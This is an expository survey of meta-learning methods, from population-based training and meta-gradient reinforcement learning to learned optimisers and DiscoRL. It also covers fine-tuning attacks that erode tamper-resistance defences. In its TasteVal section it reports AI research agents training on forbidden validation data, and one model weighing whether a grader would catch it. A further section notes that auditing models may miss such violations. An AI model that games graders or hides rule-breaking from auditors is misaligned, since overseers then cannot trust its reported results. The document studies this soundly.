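Simulating longer attacks quickly takes a lot of compute. With 64 simulated fine-tuning steps per outer step, 750 outer steps require 48,000 fine-tuning steps. Simulating 1,000-step attacks would require 750,000, and an attacker could still train for longer.

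Later tests found that this weakness is general. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six other defences and found that continued fine-tuning wore down the resistance of all of them, to different degrees. It places MLAC and TAR among the methods that protect against only a short simulated attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) varied the type and settings of the attack instead. Current defences largely failed, and every model tested, including the released version of TAR, had at least one serious vulnerability. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves warned that attackers could eventually get round tamper resistance, and recommended using it alongside other protections to make attacks harder.

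## One task: setting hyperparameters while a model trains

With only one task, an outer loop has no later tasks to benefit, so its computation is worthwhile only if it improves results on that task. It can do this by finding better hyperparameters than an engineer would, changing them during training, or moving computation away from learners that are doing badly.

The main methods differ in how often they take an outer step. Bayesian optimisation takes one per training run, population-based training (PBT) takes many during a run, and meta-gradient reinforcement learning takes one after every inner step.

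### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results of past runs. For any untried hyperparameter settings, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty. A common rule adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction and tries the settings with the highest sum. Suppose a learning rate of 0.01 has a predicted accuracy of 80% with an uncertainty of 1 point, and a rate of 0.1 has a predicted accuracy of 78% with an uncertainty of 4 points. If the multiple is 2, the sums are 82 and 86, so the next run uses 0.1. If that run goes badly, the prediction and the uncertainty both fall there, and the search returns to rates near 0.01.

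Each trial is a complete training run, so the horizon equals the lifetime and there is no short-horizon bias. But every run starts from new random weights, and only a score passes from one run to the next. The runs also have to happen one after another, so 20 trials of a model that takes a week to train would take 20 weeks. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* lists ways to speed this up, such as stopping poor runs early or training several models at once, but notes that even the parallel versions need several rounds.

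Schedules are also hard to search. A hyperparameter that can be set to any of ten values at each of 100 points in training has 10<sup>100</sup> possible schedules, so engineers usually search over constant values or a simple curve with a few adjustable numbers.

### How population-based training works

PBT starts like random search, with many learners that have different weights and hyperparameters. It then compares them during training. In the version that ranks the whole population, it works as follows:

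```
start N learners, each with its own weights θ and hyperparameters h
for each learner, in parallel, until training ends:
    train θ for one interval, using h
    score the learner on the outer measure
    if its score is in the bottom 20% of the population:
        pick a learner at random from the top 20%
        copy that learner's θ and h
        multiply each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, at random
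keep the learner with the highest score
```

In a population of 40, the eight worst learners become altered copies of the eight best, and the other 32 continue unchanged. Another version compares a learner with another chosen at random and copies that one only if a statistical test shows it is better. The learners do not have to wait for each other, so the process takes about as long as a single training run, though a population of N learners uses N times the computation.

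Multiplying a hyperparameter once by 1.2 and once by 0.8 reduces it to 96% of its original value. After 25 increases and 25 decreases, it is at 36%. So even without selection, a typical line of copies drifts towards lower learning rates.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* uses a toy problem to show why copying weights matters. Two learners try to maximise 1.2 − (θ<sub>1</sub>² + θ<sub>2</sub>²), starting from θ<sub>1</sub> = θ<sub>2</sub> = 0.9. They can follow only the gradient of 1.2 − (h<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub>² + h<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub>²), where h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> are hyperparameters. One learner has h = (1, 0), so it reduces θ<sub>1</sub> and leaves θ<sub>2</sub> at 0.9. The other has h = (0, 1) and does the opposite. Trained separately, neither gets beyond 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. With PBT, the weaker learner copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly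 changes its direction. The pair then reaches the maximum of 1.2, with most of the improvement coming from the copying.

Copying a learner's weights copies everything it has learned, including what it learned by luck. A game-playing learner might stumble on a shortcut even though its hyperparameters are no better than the others', and the next outer steps would spread the shortcut through the population. Bayesian optimisation would only record a high score for those hyperparameters, and the next run would have to find the shortcut again. Doulazmi and colleagues found that copying successful learners can greatly improve performance even when every learner has the same fixed hyperparameters. PBT therefore selects behaviour directly, as well as ways of learning, so it can reveal incentives that the inner training signal hides.

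### Results from 2017

The DeepMind researchers who developed PBT compared it with random search on games, using the same number of learners. For translation and image generation, they compared it with hand-tuned schedules.

| Problem | Learners | Measure | Baseline | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments | 40 | Score relative to humans | 93% | 106% |
| Four Atari games | 80 | Score relative to humans | 147% | 181% |
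| Six small StarCraft II games | 30 | Score relative to humans | 36% | 39% |
| English-to-German translation | 32 | BLEU, overlap with reference translations | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | Inception score, based on an image classifier | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The translation result is notable because the baseline had already been heavily tuned by hand and with Bayesian optimisation. PBT found a similar learning-rate schedule by itself. The rate started low, rose by three orders of magnitude, and then decayed roughly exponentially.

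The researchers also tested parts of the method separately on DeepMind Lab. Copying only weights helped somewhat, but both copying weights and adapting hyperparameters worked best. Training from the start with PBT's final hyperparameters did worse than full PBT, so part of the benefit came from changing them during training. Populations of ten or fewer learners gave erratic and often worse results, while 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains.

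In 2019, agents trained with PBT reached human level in a capture-the-flag version of Quake III and grandmaster level in full games of StarCraft II.

### Greedy selection and later versions

The original paper called PBT "inherently greedy", and PBT's short-horizon bias later caused the failures on image classifiers and simulated robots described above. Doulazmi and colleagues add that the bias reinforces itself, because copying removes the learners with higher learning rates, which were the most likely to find a better solution elsewhere.

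Several variants of PBT improve parts of the algorithm other than the interval and the score. Population Based Bandits (PB2) combines PBT with Bayesian optimisation. As Chebykin and colleagues explain, it replaces the random changes to hyperparameters with choices based on a statistical model. This is particularly useful in small populations, which can try only a few changes at a time. BG-PBT also searches over network architectures. Because the old weights do not fit a network of a different shape, it trains the new network to imitate the old one.

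*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied PBT to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training is often unstable, and a model that collapses may not recover. The method, PBPT, trained eight copies of a language model with four or nine billion parameters, using four GPUs per copy for 66 or 90 hours. The outer loop could change the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the reinforcement-learning objective.

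These changes affect how long a training step takes, sometimes by orders of magnitude. PBPT therefore compares learners that have trained for the same amount of time, so that a learner cannot rank higher just by using more computation. It also replaces learners less readily than the original does. If a learner in the bottom quarter is moderately far behind the best, it keeps its weights and receives new hyperparameters. It copies another learner's weights only if it is far behind.

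On two sets of reasoning problems and two sets of tool-use tasks, PBPT did better on average than eight independent runs with the same computation. In another test, on logic puzzles, both methods started with deliberately poor hyperparameters. The independent runs lost their early gains, while PBPT found better settings and kept improving.

### Meta-gradient reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually trains on a discounted return, R<sub>1</sub> + γR<sub>2</sub> + γ²R<sub>3</sub> + …, where the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. A delay of 100 steps reduces a reward's weight to 37% if γ is 0.99 and to 61% if γ is 0.995. A lower γ often speeds up learning but can produce a policy that neglects the long term, so the best value may rise during training.

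Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, let an outer loop adjust γ after every inner step:

1. Take one inner step on a stretch of play, using the return with the current γ.
2. Score the updated policy on another stretch of play, using a fixed reference value γ′.
3. Calculate how a small change in γ would have altered the inner step, and through it the score.
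4. Move γ in the direction that raises the score, and continue training from the updated policy.

If f(θ, γ) is the change that the inner step makes to the parameters θ, and J′ is the score with γ′, the meta-gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J'(\theta + f(\theta,\gamma))\,\frac{\partial f(\theta,\gamma)}{\partial \gamma}$$

For example, suppose an action brings no reward for two steps and then a reward of 1. Its return is γ², so a higher γ makes the inner step favour the action more strongly. The outer step raises γ if favouring the action more would raise the score on the second stretch of play, and lowers γ if it would lower that score.

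This formula includes only the latest inner step. The full forward-mode calculation would also follow the effects of γ on earlier steps, which requires multiplying by a large matrix at every step. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver proposed replacing that matrix with a single number between 0 and 1, and set the number to 0 in their main experiments. The interval and horizon were therefore both one inner step, but the score still reflected rewards far into the game because it used a long-term return. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that most methods of this type take one inner step per outer step, although some later ones improved results by using several.

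The researchers trained a separate agent on each of 57 Atari games, so this is single-task meta-learning repeated 57 times. Besides γ, the outer loop could adjust λ, which controls how much the return relies on observed rewards rather than the agent's own predictions of later ones. The table gives the median score relative to humans when games started from positions in human play.

| What the outer loop adjusted | γ or γ′ = 0.99 | γ or γ′ = 0.995 |
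|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144.4% | 211.9% |
| λ | 156.6% | 214.2% |
| γ | 233.2% | 267.9% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% |

Raising γ by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 improved the baseline by 67.5 percentage points, and adjusting both settings automatically added another 81. Changing one number therefore gave much of the advantage over the original agent. Even when the outer loop adjusted both settings, the result was 221.6% or 292.9%, depending on the γ′ that people had chosen for the score.

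An agent predicts future returns as it learns, and changing γ during training makes those predictions wrong because it changes the definition of the return. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver solved this by giving the agent γ as an input. Without that input, the version that adjusted γ scored only 183%, which was worse than leaving γ at 0.995.

### Overfitting the validation data

Any outer loop that selects learners by score will sometimes select one that was merely lucky. PBPT ranked its learners on 229 validation puzzles in one experiment and on 55 tasks in another. If all eight learners were equally good and had a 50% chance of solving each problem, the best of the eight would score about 55% on average with 229 problems and about 60% with 55. PBPT copies weights only when the gap in scores is large, which is a reasonable precaution against this noise.

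A learner may do well through random luck, which disappears when the program tests it again. It may also do well because the problems it is tested on happen to suit it. This advantage lasts as long as the outer loop uses the same problems, and repeatedly selecting learners on those problems can increase it.

The usual safeguard is a third set of data that neither loop uses. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues used training data for the inner steps, validation data for selection, and test data only for the reported results. In the original translation experiment, PBT raised the BLEU score by 0.52 on the validation data and by 0.35 on the test data. The smaller test gain is consistent with overfitting to the validation data, but the two sets contain different texts, so the gains are not strictly comparable.

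Meta-gradients have a similar problem if the same experience is used both to compute the inner step and to score it, because the same random noise then affects both. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver therefore scored each step on different experience. To avoid collecting extra data, they used each stretch of play as training data for one step and validation data for another.

### The outer measure as the goal of training

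Testing on fresh data can reveal overfitting to a sample, but it cannot reveal a fault in the measure itself. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to imitate good answers and uses PBT with the learners ranked by user ratings. If users rate flattery higher, PBT will copy the learners that flatter, even though the inner loss does not reward flattery. In a test with new users, those learners would still get high ratings.

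Whatever the outer loop measures becomes the effective goal of training. PBT's developers saw this as an advantage, because it let them optimise the result they cared about instead of a differentiable substitute. They also saw the risk that a model could score well by exploiting quirks of the measure. Image generators are often judged by the Inception score, which uses a standard image classifier. In their experiment, PBT selected generators with a different classifier, and the developers kept the standard one for the final evaluation. This protects against generators that exploit one classifier's quirks, but not against weaknesses that both classifiers share.

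The fixed γ′ in meta-gradient reinforcement learning has a similar purpose. In a game with only positive rewards, an outer loop that could change the discount factor in its own score would raise the score just by raising the discount factor, even if the agent played no better. People must therefore choose γ′, which determines how far into the future rewards count toward the outer loop's score. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver mention that this horizon could span many episodes.

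### AI agents that choose the experiments

As of 2026, the outer loop can also be an AI agent that reads the results of one experiment and designs the next. The meta-parameters then include the whole training recipe, from the data to the loss function, and the interval is one experiment.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well agents do this on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The task stays the same within each attempt. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and interprets the results. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, always writes and runs the code, so differences in programming skill do not affect the comparison. Each attempt may use 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The Researcher sees validation scores but not the test score that decides its result.

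The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and used the best attempt as the baseline. Their main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computation the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computation the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score relative to the expert | Experiments per attempt |
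|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 | 25 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | | 1.00 | 49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 | 44 |

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before. Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months both before and after that date. The recent acceleration is therefore more in how quickly agents reach a good result than in how good the result is. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, so agents could also make many more attempts for the same money.

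The agents mostly combined known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn used another model to classify 540 final submissions by novelty. None contained an invented component, and neither did the human submissions.

The experts were better at recognising noise. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Clear scores helped the agents considerably. When the researchers withheld the validation data and the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The multiplier of the older Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. Opus 4.5 often made its own validation set from its training data, but results on that set predicted the test score poorly.

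Some agents also broke the rules. A third of the invalid submissions involved training on the validation data, which every task forbids. An auditing model found no violations in the final submissions of the best four models, but the threat of being caught may partly explain this. Fable 5.1 discussed a possible grader in about half of the 16 attempts the researchers examined for such mentions. In one, it weighed a modest gain against the risk that a grader would disqualify it for tuning on the validation data.

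### Evolution compared with language models that write code

An agent can also improve the learning algorithm itself. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several outer loops for this purpose. One used evolution strategies to train a small neural network that replaces part of a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Another used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to write the replacement as code, test it, and propose a better version based on the results.

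They ran most comparisons twice, once with single-task meta-learning, where the outer loop trained on one simulated robot, and once with multi-task meta-learning, where it trained on a group of simple video games. Which method worked better depended mainly on which part of the algorithm it replaced.

| Part of the algorithm | Better on the training environments | Better on new environments |
|---|---|---|
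| Penalty for large changes to the policy | Evolution | Language model |
| Simple optimiser with few inputs | Language model | Language model |
| Optimiser with many inputs, no memory | Evolution | Evolution |
| Optimiser with many inputs and a memory | Evolution | Language model |

The language model's best proposals stayed close to the established algorithm it started from, which explains why they worked in new environments but sometimes did worse than a network that had specialised in the training environments. When given many inputs, such as the depth of each layer and the fraction of training completed, the model could not use most of them, and many of its programs produced errors. It also needed an existing algorithm to improve on, so the researchers could not test it on one recurrent learning rule that had no suitable formula.

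The language model needed far fewer trials. Such systems usually test tens of algorithms, while an evolutionary search over programs can require tens of thousands. The model's code was also easy to read and came with an explanation, whereas the evolved networks were almost impossible to interpret.

The comparison favoured the language model's optimisers, because their learning rate was tuned separately for each environment. Each method also produced only one algorithm per setting. o3-mini is far behind current models (the larger o3 had a compute multiplier of 0.08 on TasteVal), so the failures with many inputs may no longer occur.

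### How far people can check each outer step

The number of outer steps in a run largely decides whether people can check them one by one.

| Outer loop | Outer steps or decisions | What a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-gradients on one Atari game | At least tens of thousands | Small changes to one or two numbers |
| PBT for translation | 6,400 comparisons | Scores, hyperparameters and copied weights |
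| Language model writing algorithms | Tens | Code with an explanation |
| Agent in TasteVal | About 24 | A plan and a report in plain language |

For the first two, checking each step is impractical and would reveal little, because a reviewer cannot tell from the weights what behaviour PBT has just copied. People can instead check the outer measure before training starts and test the surviving learners for behaviour it might have favoured.

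A person could approve each of an agent's experiments, but this would soon cost more than the research. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed for experts, six minutes on each of 24 experiments costs $286, about as much as the whole attempt by Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn used language models to review every plan and report, and people confirmed only the violations that the auditing model had flagged, so any violation it missed would probably have gone unnoticed.

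Reading a plan is also not enough to judge its result. The typical errors were treating noise as progress and using data that was off limits to the agent. To catch these errors, a reviewer needs repeated runs, a record of which data the agent used, and a test score that the agent cannot see. Similarly, a person can read the code for an update rule and understand it without knowing what a learner will do after a million steps of it.

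Without a score, people have to judge for themselves which experiment is better, and they often disagree. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, looking for pairs on which researchers agree. Even so, Anthropic estimated that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal only 77% of the time.

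## Learned optimisers and learned reinforcement-learning rules

A learned optimiser replaces the hand-written update rule, rather than only setting hyperparameters. A learned reinforcement-learning rule works one stage earlier and sets the targets that the gradients move an agent towards.

### How a small network replaces Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient (the momentum) and one of the squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate. A learned optimiser keeps similar averages but passes them to a neural network, which computes the step.

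Andrychowicz and colleagues designed the network to handle one parameter at a time, because a network that read all the gradients of a large model at once would be enormous. Their recurrent network has two layers of 20 units. It uses the same weights for every parameter but keeps a separate memory for each, so one optimiser can train models of any size.

Many later designs use a plain feed-forward network and supply the memory as ready-made averages. Huang and colleagues list 39 inputs for each parameter in a common version:

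| Input | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Current gradient and current value of the parameter | 2 |
| Momentum, averaged over three different timescales | 3 |
| Average squared gradient, and one divided by its square root | 2 |
| Each momentum divided by the root of the average squared gradient, as in Adam | 3 |
| Average squared gradients for the parameter's row and column of the weight matrix, and their inverse roots | 12 |
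| Gradient and momentum rescaled by the row and column averages | 6 |
| Number of steps taken so far, on scales from 1 to 100,000 | 11 |

The row and column averages give the network some information about neighbouring parameters and use little memory. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million parameters but needs only 2,000 averages per timescale.

The network outputs a direction d and a magnitude m for each parameter, and the update is

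$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

where λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are usually both 0.001. If d is 1 and m is 0, the parameter falls by 0.001. If m rises to 700, the step doubles to about 0.002. The small constants keep the steps modest at the start of meta-training, when the outputs are still close to random.

Adam's ratio is among the inputs, so the network could imitate Adam closely by copying that input to d and leaving m at zero. Meta-training searches for an update rule that works better. Moudgil and colleagues describe a version with two hidden layers of four units and fewer than 200 parameters. The network has to stay small because it runs for every parameter at every step. Moudgil and colleagues' own optimiser, Celo2, needs about five times the memory of the model's parameters alone, while Adam needs about three times.

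### The loss that trains the optimiser

Most researchers follow Andrychowicz and colleagues and weight the losses at all steps of a run equally. This favours fast early progress. Suppose one optimiser produces losses of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 over four steps, and another 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The sums are 1.9 and 2.5, so the first optimiser scores better in the outer loop, although the second ends with half the loss.

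In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained their optimiser to minimise only the final loss and found that it then trained models to lower losses than if they had used the average loss. But during training, a model's loss could stay flat for long stretches or even rise before it fell.

To minimise the outer loss, Andrychowicz and colleagues backpropagated through the training steps. A change in φ alters the parameters and therefore the gradients that the optimiser receives later, but they ignored this effect on the gradients to avoid computing second derivatives. Many later projects have used evolution strategies instead, because meta-gradients through long runs tend to explode. VeLO used ordinary evolution strategies, and Celo2 used persistent evolution strategies.

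### An optimiser for one problem or for many

A learned optimiser trained on one problem can adapt to the particulars of that problem, such as the typical size of its gradients. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained a separate optimiser for each of four small problems. Three of the problems stayed the same from run to run, so those experiments were single-task. The fourth drew new regression problems for each run. All four optimisers had a lower average loss during training than Adam and two other standard methods, even though the researchers had tuned those methods over 2,500 combinations of settings per problem.

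Metz and colleagues agree that meta-training on a single task gives an excellent optimiser for that task, but for most applications the meta-training takes more computation than it saves. They therefore spread the computation over many tasks. Meta-training VeLO took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip). If VeLO halved the computation of every later training run, it would save as much as its meta-training used once it had replaced 8,000 TPU-months of ordinary training. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, add that only new tasks count towards this total, because the outer loop has already found good solutions to the training tasks.

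Learned optimisers also tend to fail on new tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their MNIST optimiser on a network with one hidden layer of 20 units. It still beat standard methods on a network with 40 units and on one with two hidden layers, but it stopped working when they replaced the network's sigmoid activation function with ReLU, another common one. It also outperformed those methods over 200 steps, twice the length of its training runs, but *Learning Gradient Descent* (Lv, Jiang and Li, 2017) reports that the loss increases dramatically over much longer runs.

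### VeLO and the attempt to scale up

VeLO was an attempt to solve this problem with varied tasks and a lot of computation. A program generated its training tasks by randomly combining network types, datasets, loss functions and layer sizes. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips. Because losses on these tasks have very different scales, the outer loop rescaled each task's meta-gradient to length one before averaging, so that a few tasks with large losses would not dominate the average.

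The optimiser has two levels. For each weight matrix, a recurrent network with 512 units takes as input summary statistics for the matrix, the training loss and the fraction of training completed. It outputs the weights of a tiny network with two hidden layers of four units, and this tiny network computes the updates for the matrix. The recurrent network runs only once per matrix, so it adds little computation.

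Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks that resembled its training tasks. Without tuning, it trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all of them, and more than four times as fast on about half. But it fell behind tuned baselines on models above roughly 500 million parameters, and on an eight-billion-parameter language model it was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimiser.

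Rezk and colleagues then ran VeLO on four larger tasks from an independent benchmark. After a fixed number of steps, they compared it with five hand-designed optimisers at default settings.

| Task | Lowest training loss, hand-designed | Training loss, VeLO |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on advertisements | 0.1220 | 0.1229 |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.2692 | 0.2804 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 0.0470 | 0.1046 |
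| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.0165 | 0.0153 |

VeLO had the lowest training loss only on the molecule task, even though Metz and colleagues had found that this was the one task in the same benchmark where it did worse than tuned Adam. Such results depend heavily on the choice and tuning of the competing optimisers.

Rezk and colleagues also dispute the claim that VeLO has no hyperparameters, because the user has to tell it how many steps the run will last. They tried setting this to the number of steps that fits within the benchmark's time limit, and to 75% of that number. VeLO reached the target training loss in time only with the smaller number on the advertising task, and only with the larger one on the molecule task.

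### Celo2

Celo2, from February 2026, scaled to larger models with far less meta-training. Its meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. It then outperformed both AdamW (the version of Adam that most developers use) and VeLO at training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times the size of its meta-training tasks.

Moudgil and colleagues achieved this mainly by reducing how much of each update the network controls. The user sets the learning rate, and the program rescales each matrix of updates to a standard size, so the network determines only the relative sizes and signs of the updates within a matrix. For the same reason, Celo2 has no magnitude output. In tests of a simpler version on a small language model, restoring that output raised the validation loss from 3.81 to 3.90.

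The training tasks also varied more than their number suggests. At the start of each run, the program multiplied the learner's parameters by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, so the optimiser had to work with gradients of very different sizes. Without this step, the validation loss of the small language model rose to 4.42.

Celo2 also borrows orthogonalisation from Muon, a hand-designed optimiser. Orthogonalising a matrix of updates adjusts it so that it changes the layer by similar amounts in every direction, including directions in which the raw gradients are small. Muon orthogonalises the momentum, while Celo2 orthogonalises the output of its learned network. Both use a version of Adam for parameters that do not form a matrix.

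Moudgil and colleagues trained a language model with 124 million parameters using a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon only in orthogonalising the learned network's output instead of plain momentum. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the final losses were nearly equal, at 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. Much of Celo2's strength on large models therefore probably comes from its hand-designed parts.

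### ELO

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues presented ELO, short for "efficient long-horizon learning", which gives the same kinds of optimiser practice beyond the 2,000-step limit of Celo2's training runs. It has two components, a resume buffer and an expert whose influence gradually fades. In outline:

```
for each training run:
    α ← fraction of meta-training completed
    with probability 0.8, resume the saved learner
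    otherwise, start a new learner
    for each inner step:
        compute the expert's update and the learned optimiser's update
        apply (1 − α) × expert's update + α × learned update
    take outer steps to reduce (1 − α) × imitation loss + α × task loss
    save the learner as it was at its lowest loss in this run
```

The resume buffer holds a single saved learner. The program saves the state with the lowest loss because the loss stalls or diverges after that point, and the optimiser needs training on this later stage. On average, four resumed runs follow each fresh start, so a learner can get far beyond 2,000 steps. The latest step any learner reached was 5,153 with a resume probability of 0.1 and 91,221 with a probability of 0.9. The buffer also stores the running sums of persistent evolution strategies, so resuming a run adds no bias to the meta-gradient.

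Early in meta-training, an untrained optimiser does badly at these late stages, and the meta-gradients become large and noisy. The expert, a hand-designed optimiser, prevents this. At the beginning, α is 0 and the learner follows the expert completely. The task loss then carries no information about the learned optimiser, whose updates are not in use, so the outer loop trains it to imitate the expert instead. The imitation loss compares the two updates:

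$$L_{\text{imitation}} = 0.7\,(1 - \cos\beta) + 0.3\,\big|\,\lVert\Delta_{\text{expert}}\rVert - \lVert\Delta_{\text{learned}}\rVert\,\big|$$

Here β is the angle between the updates, and the bars denote their lengths. If the lengths are equal and the angle is 60 degrees, the loss is 0.35. Halfway through meta-training, each optimiser contributes half of every step. At the end, the expert has no influence and only the task loss counts, so the learned optimiser can surpass the expert. The best expert was AdamW for the 39-input network and Muon for Celo2.

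Huang and colleagues tested the components separately on the 39-input network. The buffer alone made meta-training unstable and gave poor results on language models. The expert alone helped considerably, and adding the buffer improved results further, especially late in training.

Outer training used the same four tiny image tasks as Celo2, with a one-layer network of 32 units as the learner. The next table gives the time for 100,000 outer steps on one H100 chip and the accuracy of two much larger image classifiers trained on ImageNet with the finished optimisers.

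| Optimiser | Meta-training time | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, tuned | None | 75.81% | 74.03% |
| 39-input network | 3 h 14 min | 65.31% | 32.10% |
| 39-input network with ELO | 4 h 23 min | 74.08% | 75.15% |
| Celo2 | 5 h 11 min | 75.76% | 75.86% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 6 h 25 min | 76.11% | 76.42% |

Celo2 with ELO beat tuned AdamW on every task, including three language models. It also beat Muon on the language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. Huang and colleagues had chosen the resume probability partly by its results on the 124-million-parameter model, so the win over Muon on that model is slightly less convincing. Muon reached the lowest loss on the model with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that their optimisers adapt less well to changes in model size than strong hand-designed ones, and they suggest larger-scale meta-training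 as a remedy.

### An optimiser that recombines past gradients

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, from October 2026, restricts the learned part in another way. The program divides the model's parameters into groups of at most 256 and stores averages of each group's past gradients in slots, with older slots covering longer periods. A network with 37,389 parameters assigns each slot a weight and each group an overall scale s. The update is

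$$\Delta\theta = -s \sum_h a_h S_h$$

where S<sub>h</sub> is the average in slot h and the weights a<sub>h</sub> are positive and add up to 1. Suppose the latest gradient of a parameter is 2, an older average is −1, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and s is 1. The parameter then rises by 0.25, although the latest gradient alone would have lowered it.

Meta-training used 0.87 GPU-hours on four small classification tasks. It took an outer step every 10 inner steps, with a horizon of 20 and at most 64 outer steps. Averaged over 12 new tasks, the optimiser did 5.3% better than Adam at its standard settings. Against the same baseline, VeLO did 4.5% better, tuned Adam 2.9% better, and Celo2 6.0% worse. Celo2's developers tune its learning rate for each task, but this comparison used preset rates, so the result mainly shows how much Celo2 depends on tuning.

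Evidence on larger models is weak. On BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters, the new optimiser and Adam both finished with a loss of 7.410. The much smaller BERT-Tiny reached a loss of about 3.5 with the new optimiser, so neither method seems to have trained the larger model well.

### DiscoRL

An optimiser needs a loss to reduce. In reinforcement learning, people usually design that loss by hand, and much of the difference between algorithms is in how they define it. In one classic method, for example, the agent predicts the return from an action, and a formula sets the target for that prediction as the reward just received plus a discounted prediction for the next time step. DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*), replaces such formulas with a neural network called the meta-network.

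1. An agent plays in its environment. At each moment it outputs a policy and several predictions, some of which have no meaning assigned in advance.
2. The meta-network reads these outputs together with the rewards and produces a target for the policy and for each prediction.
3. The agent takes a gradient step that brings its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The outer loop measures how well the agent performs and backpropagates through 20 agent updates to find how the meta-network should change.

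If an agent chooses "left" 30% of the time and the meta-network sets a target of 50%, the next update makes "left" more likely. The meta-network is random at first, so its targets are too. It improves because the outer loop favours targets that lead to higher rewards.

DiscoRL is multi-task because many agents learn in parallel in different environments and share one meta-network. The program periodically resets the agents. Otherwise, they would all become well trained, and the meta-network would get little training on agents that are just starting to learn. An agent's lifetime contains many more than 20 updates, so short-horizon bias is possible here too.

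The first rule, Disco57, was trained on 57 Atari games. New agents that learned with it reached an interquartile mean score of 13.86 on the same games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. Since the meta-network had trained on these games, the score does not show that the rule works elsewhere. However, Disco57 also performed strongly on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels that it had never trained on. The rule can transfer because the meta-network takes an agent's predictions and rewards as input, which have the same form in every game, rather than the images on the screen.

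### How the variety of tasks affects a learned rule

Oh and colleagues also trained a second rule, Disco103, on 103 environments, adding ProcGen and a set of 3D environments to the Atari games. They tested both rules on three games that neither had been trained on, including NetHack, a complex dungeon game. Results improved with the number and variety of training environments. But a rule trained on 57 simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari than Disco57, which was trained on the same number of environments. The number of tasks therefore matters less than whether they pose the same difficulties as the tasks the rule will later be used on. A grid world may never require an agent to explore for long or process complicated images.

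The optimisers complicate this picture, because Celo2 succeeded on large models after training on only four tiny tasks, whereas VeLO failed on them despite training on an enormous variety. Celo2's form guarantees some of what VeLO had to learn from examples, such as a sensible step size for a large matrix. Variety helps most when the rule has few built-in constraints, as with DiscoRL's meta-network. Goldie and colleagues' comparison of outer loops is consistent with this, since an evolved network with many inputs sometimes did well only in its training environments.

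### How far people can read a learned rule

Metz and colleagues call learned optimisers "often even more inscrutable" than hand-designed ones. Maheswaranathan and colleagues showed that people can partly understand small ones by holding an optimiser's memory fixed and plotting its update against the gradient. For plain gradient descent, this plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. The learned optimisers' curves flattened at both ends, which limits the effect of very large gradients, as gradient clipping does.

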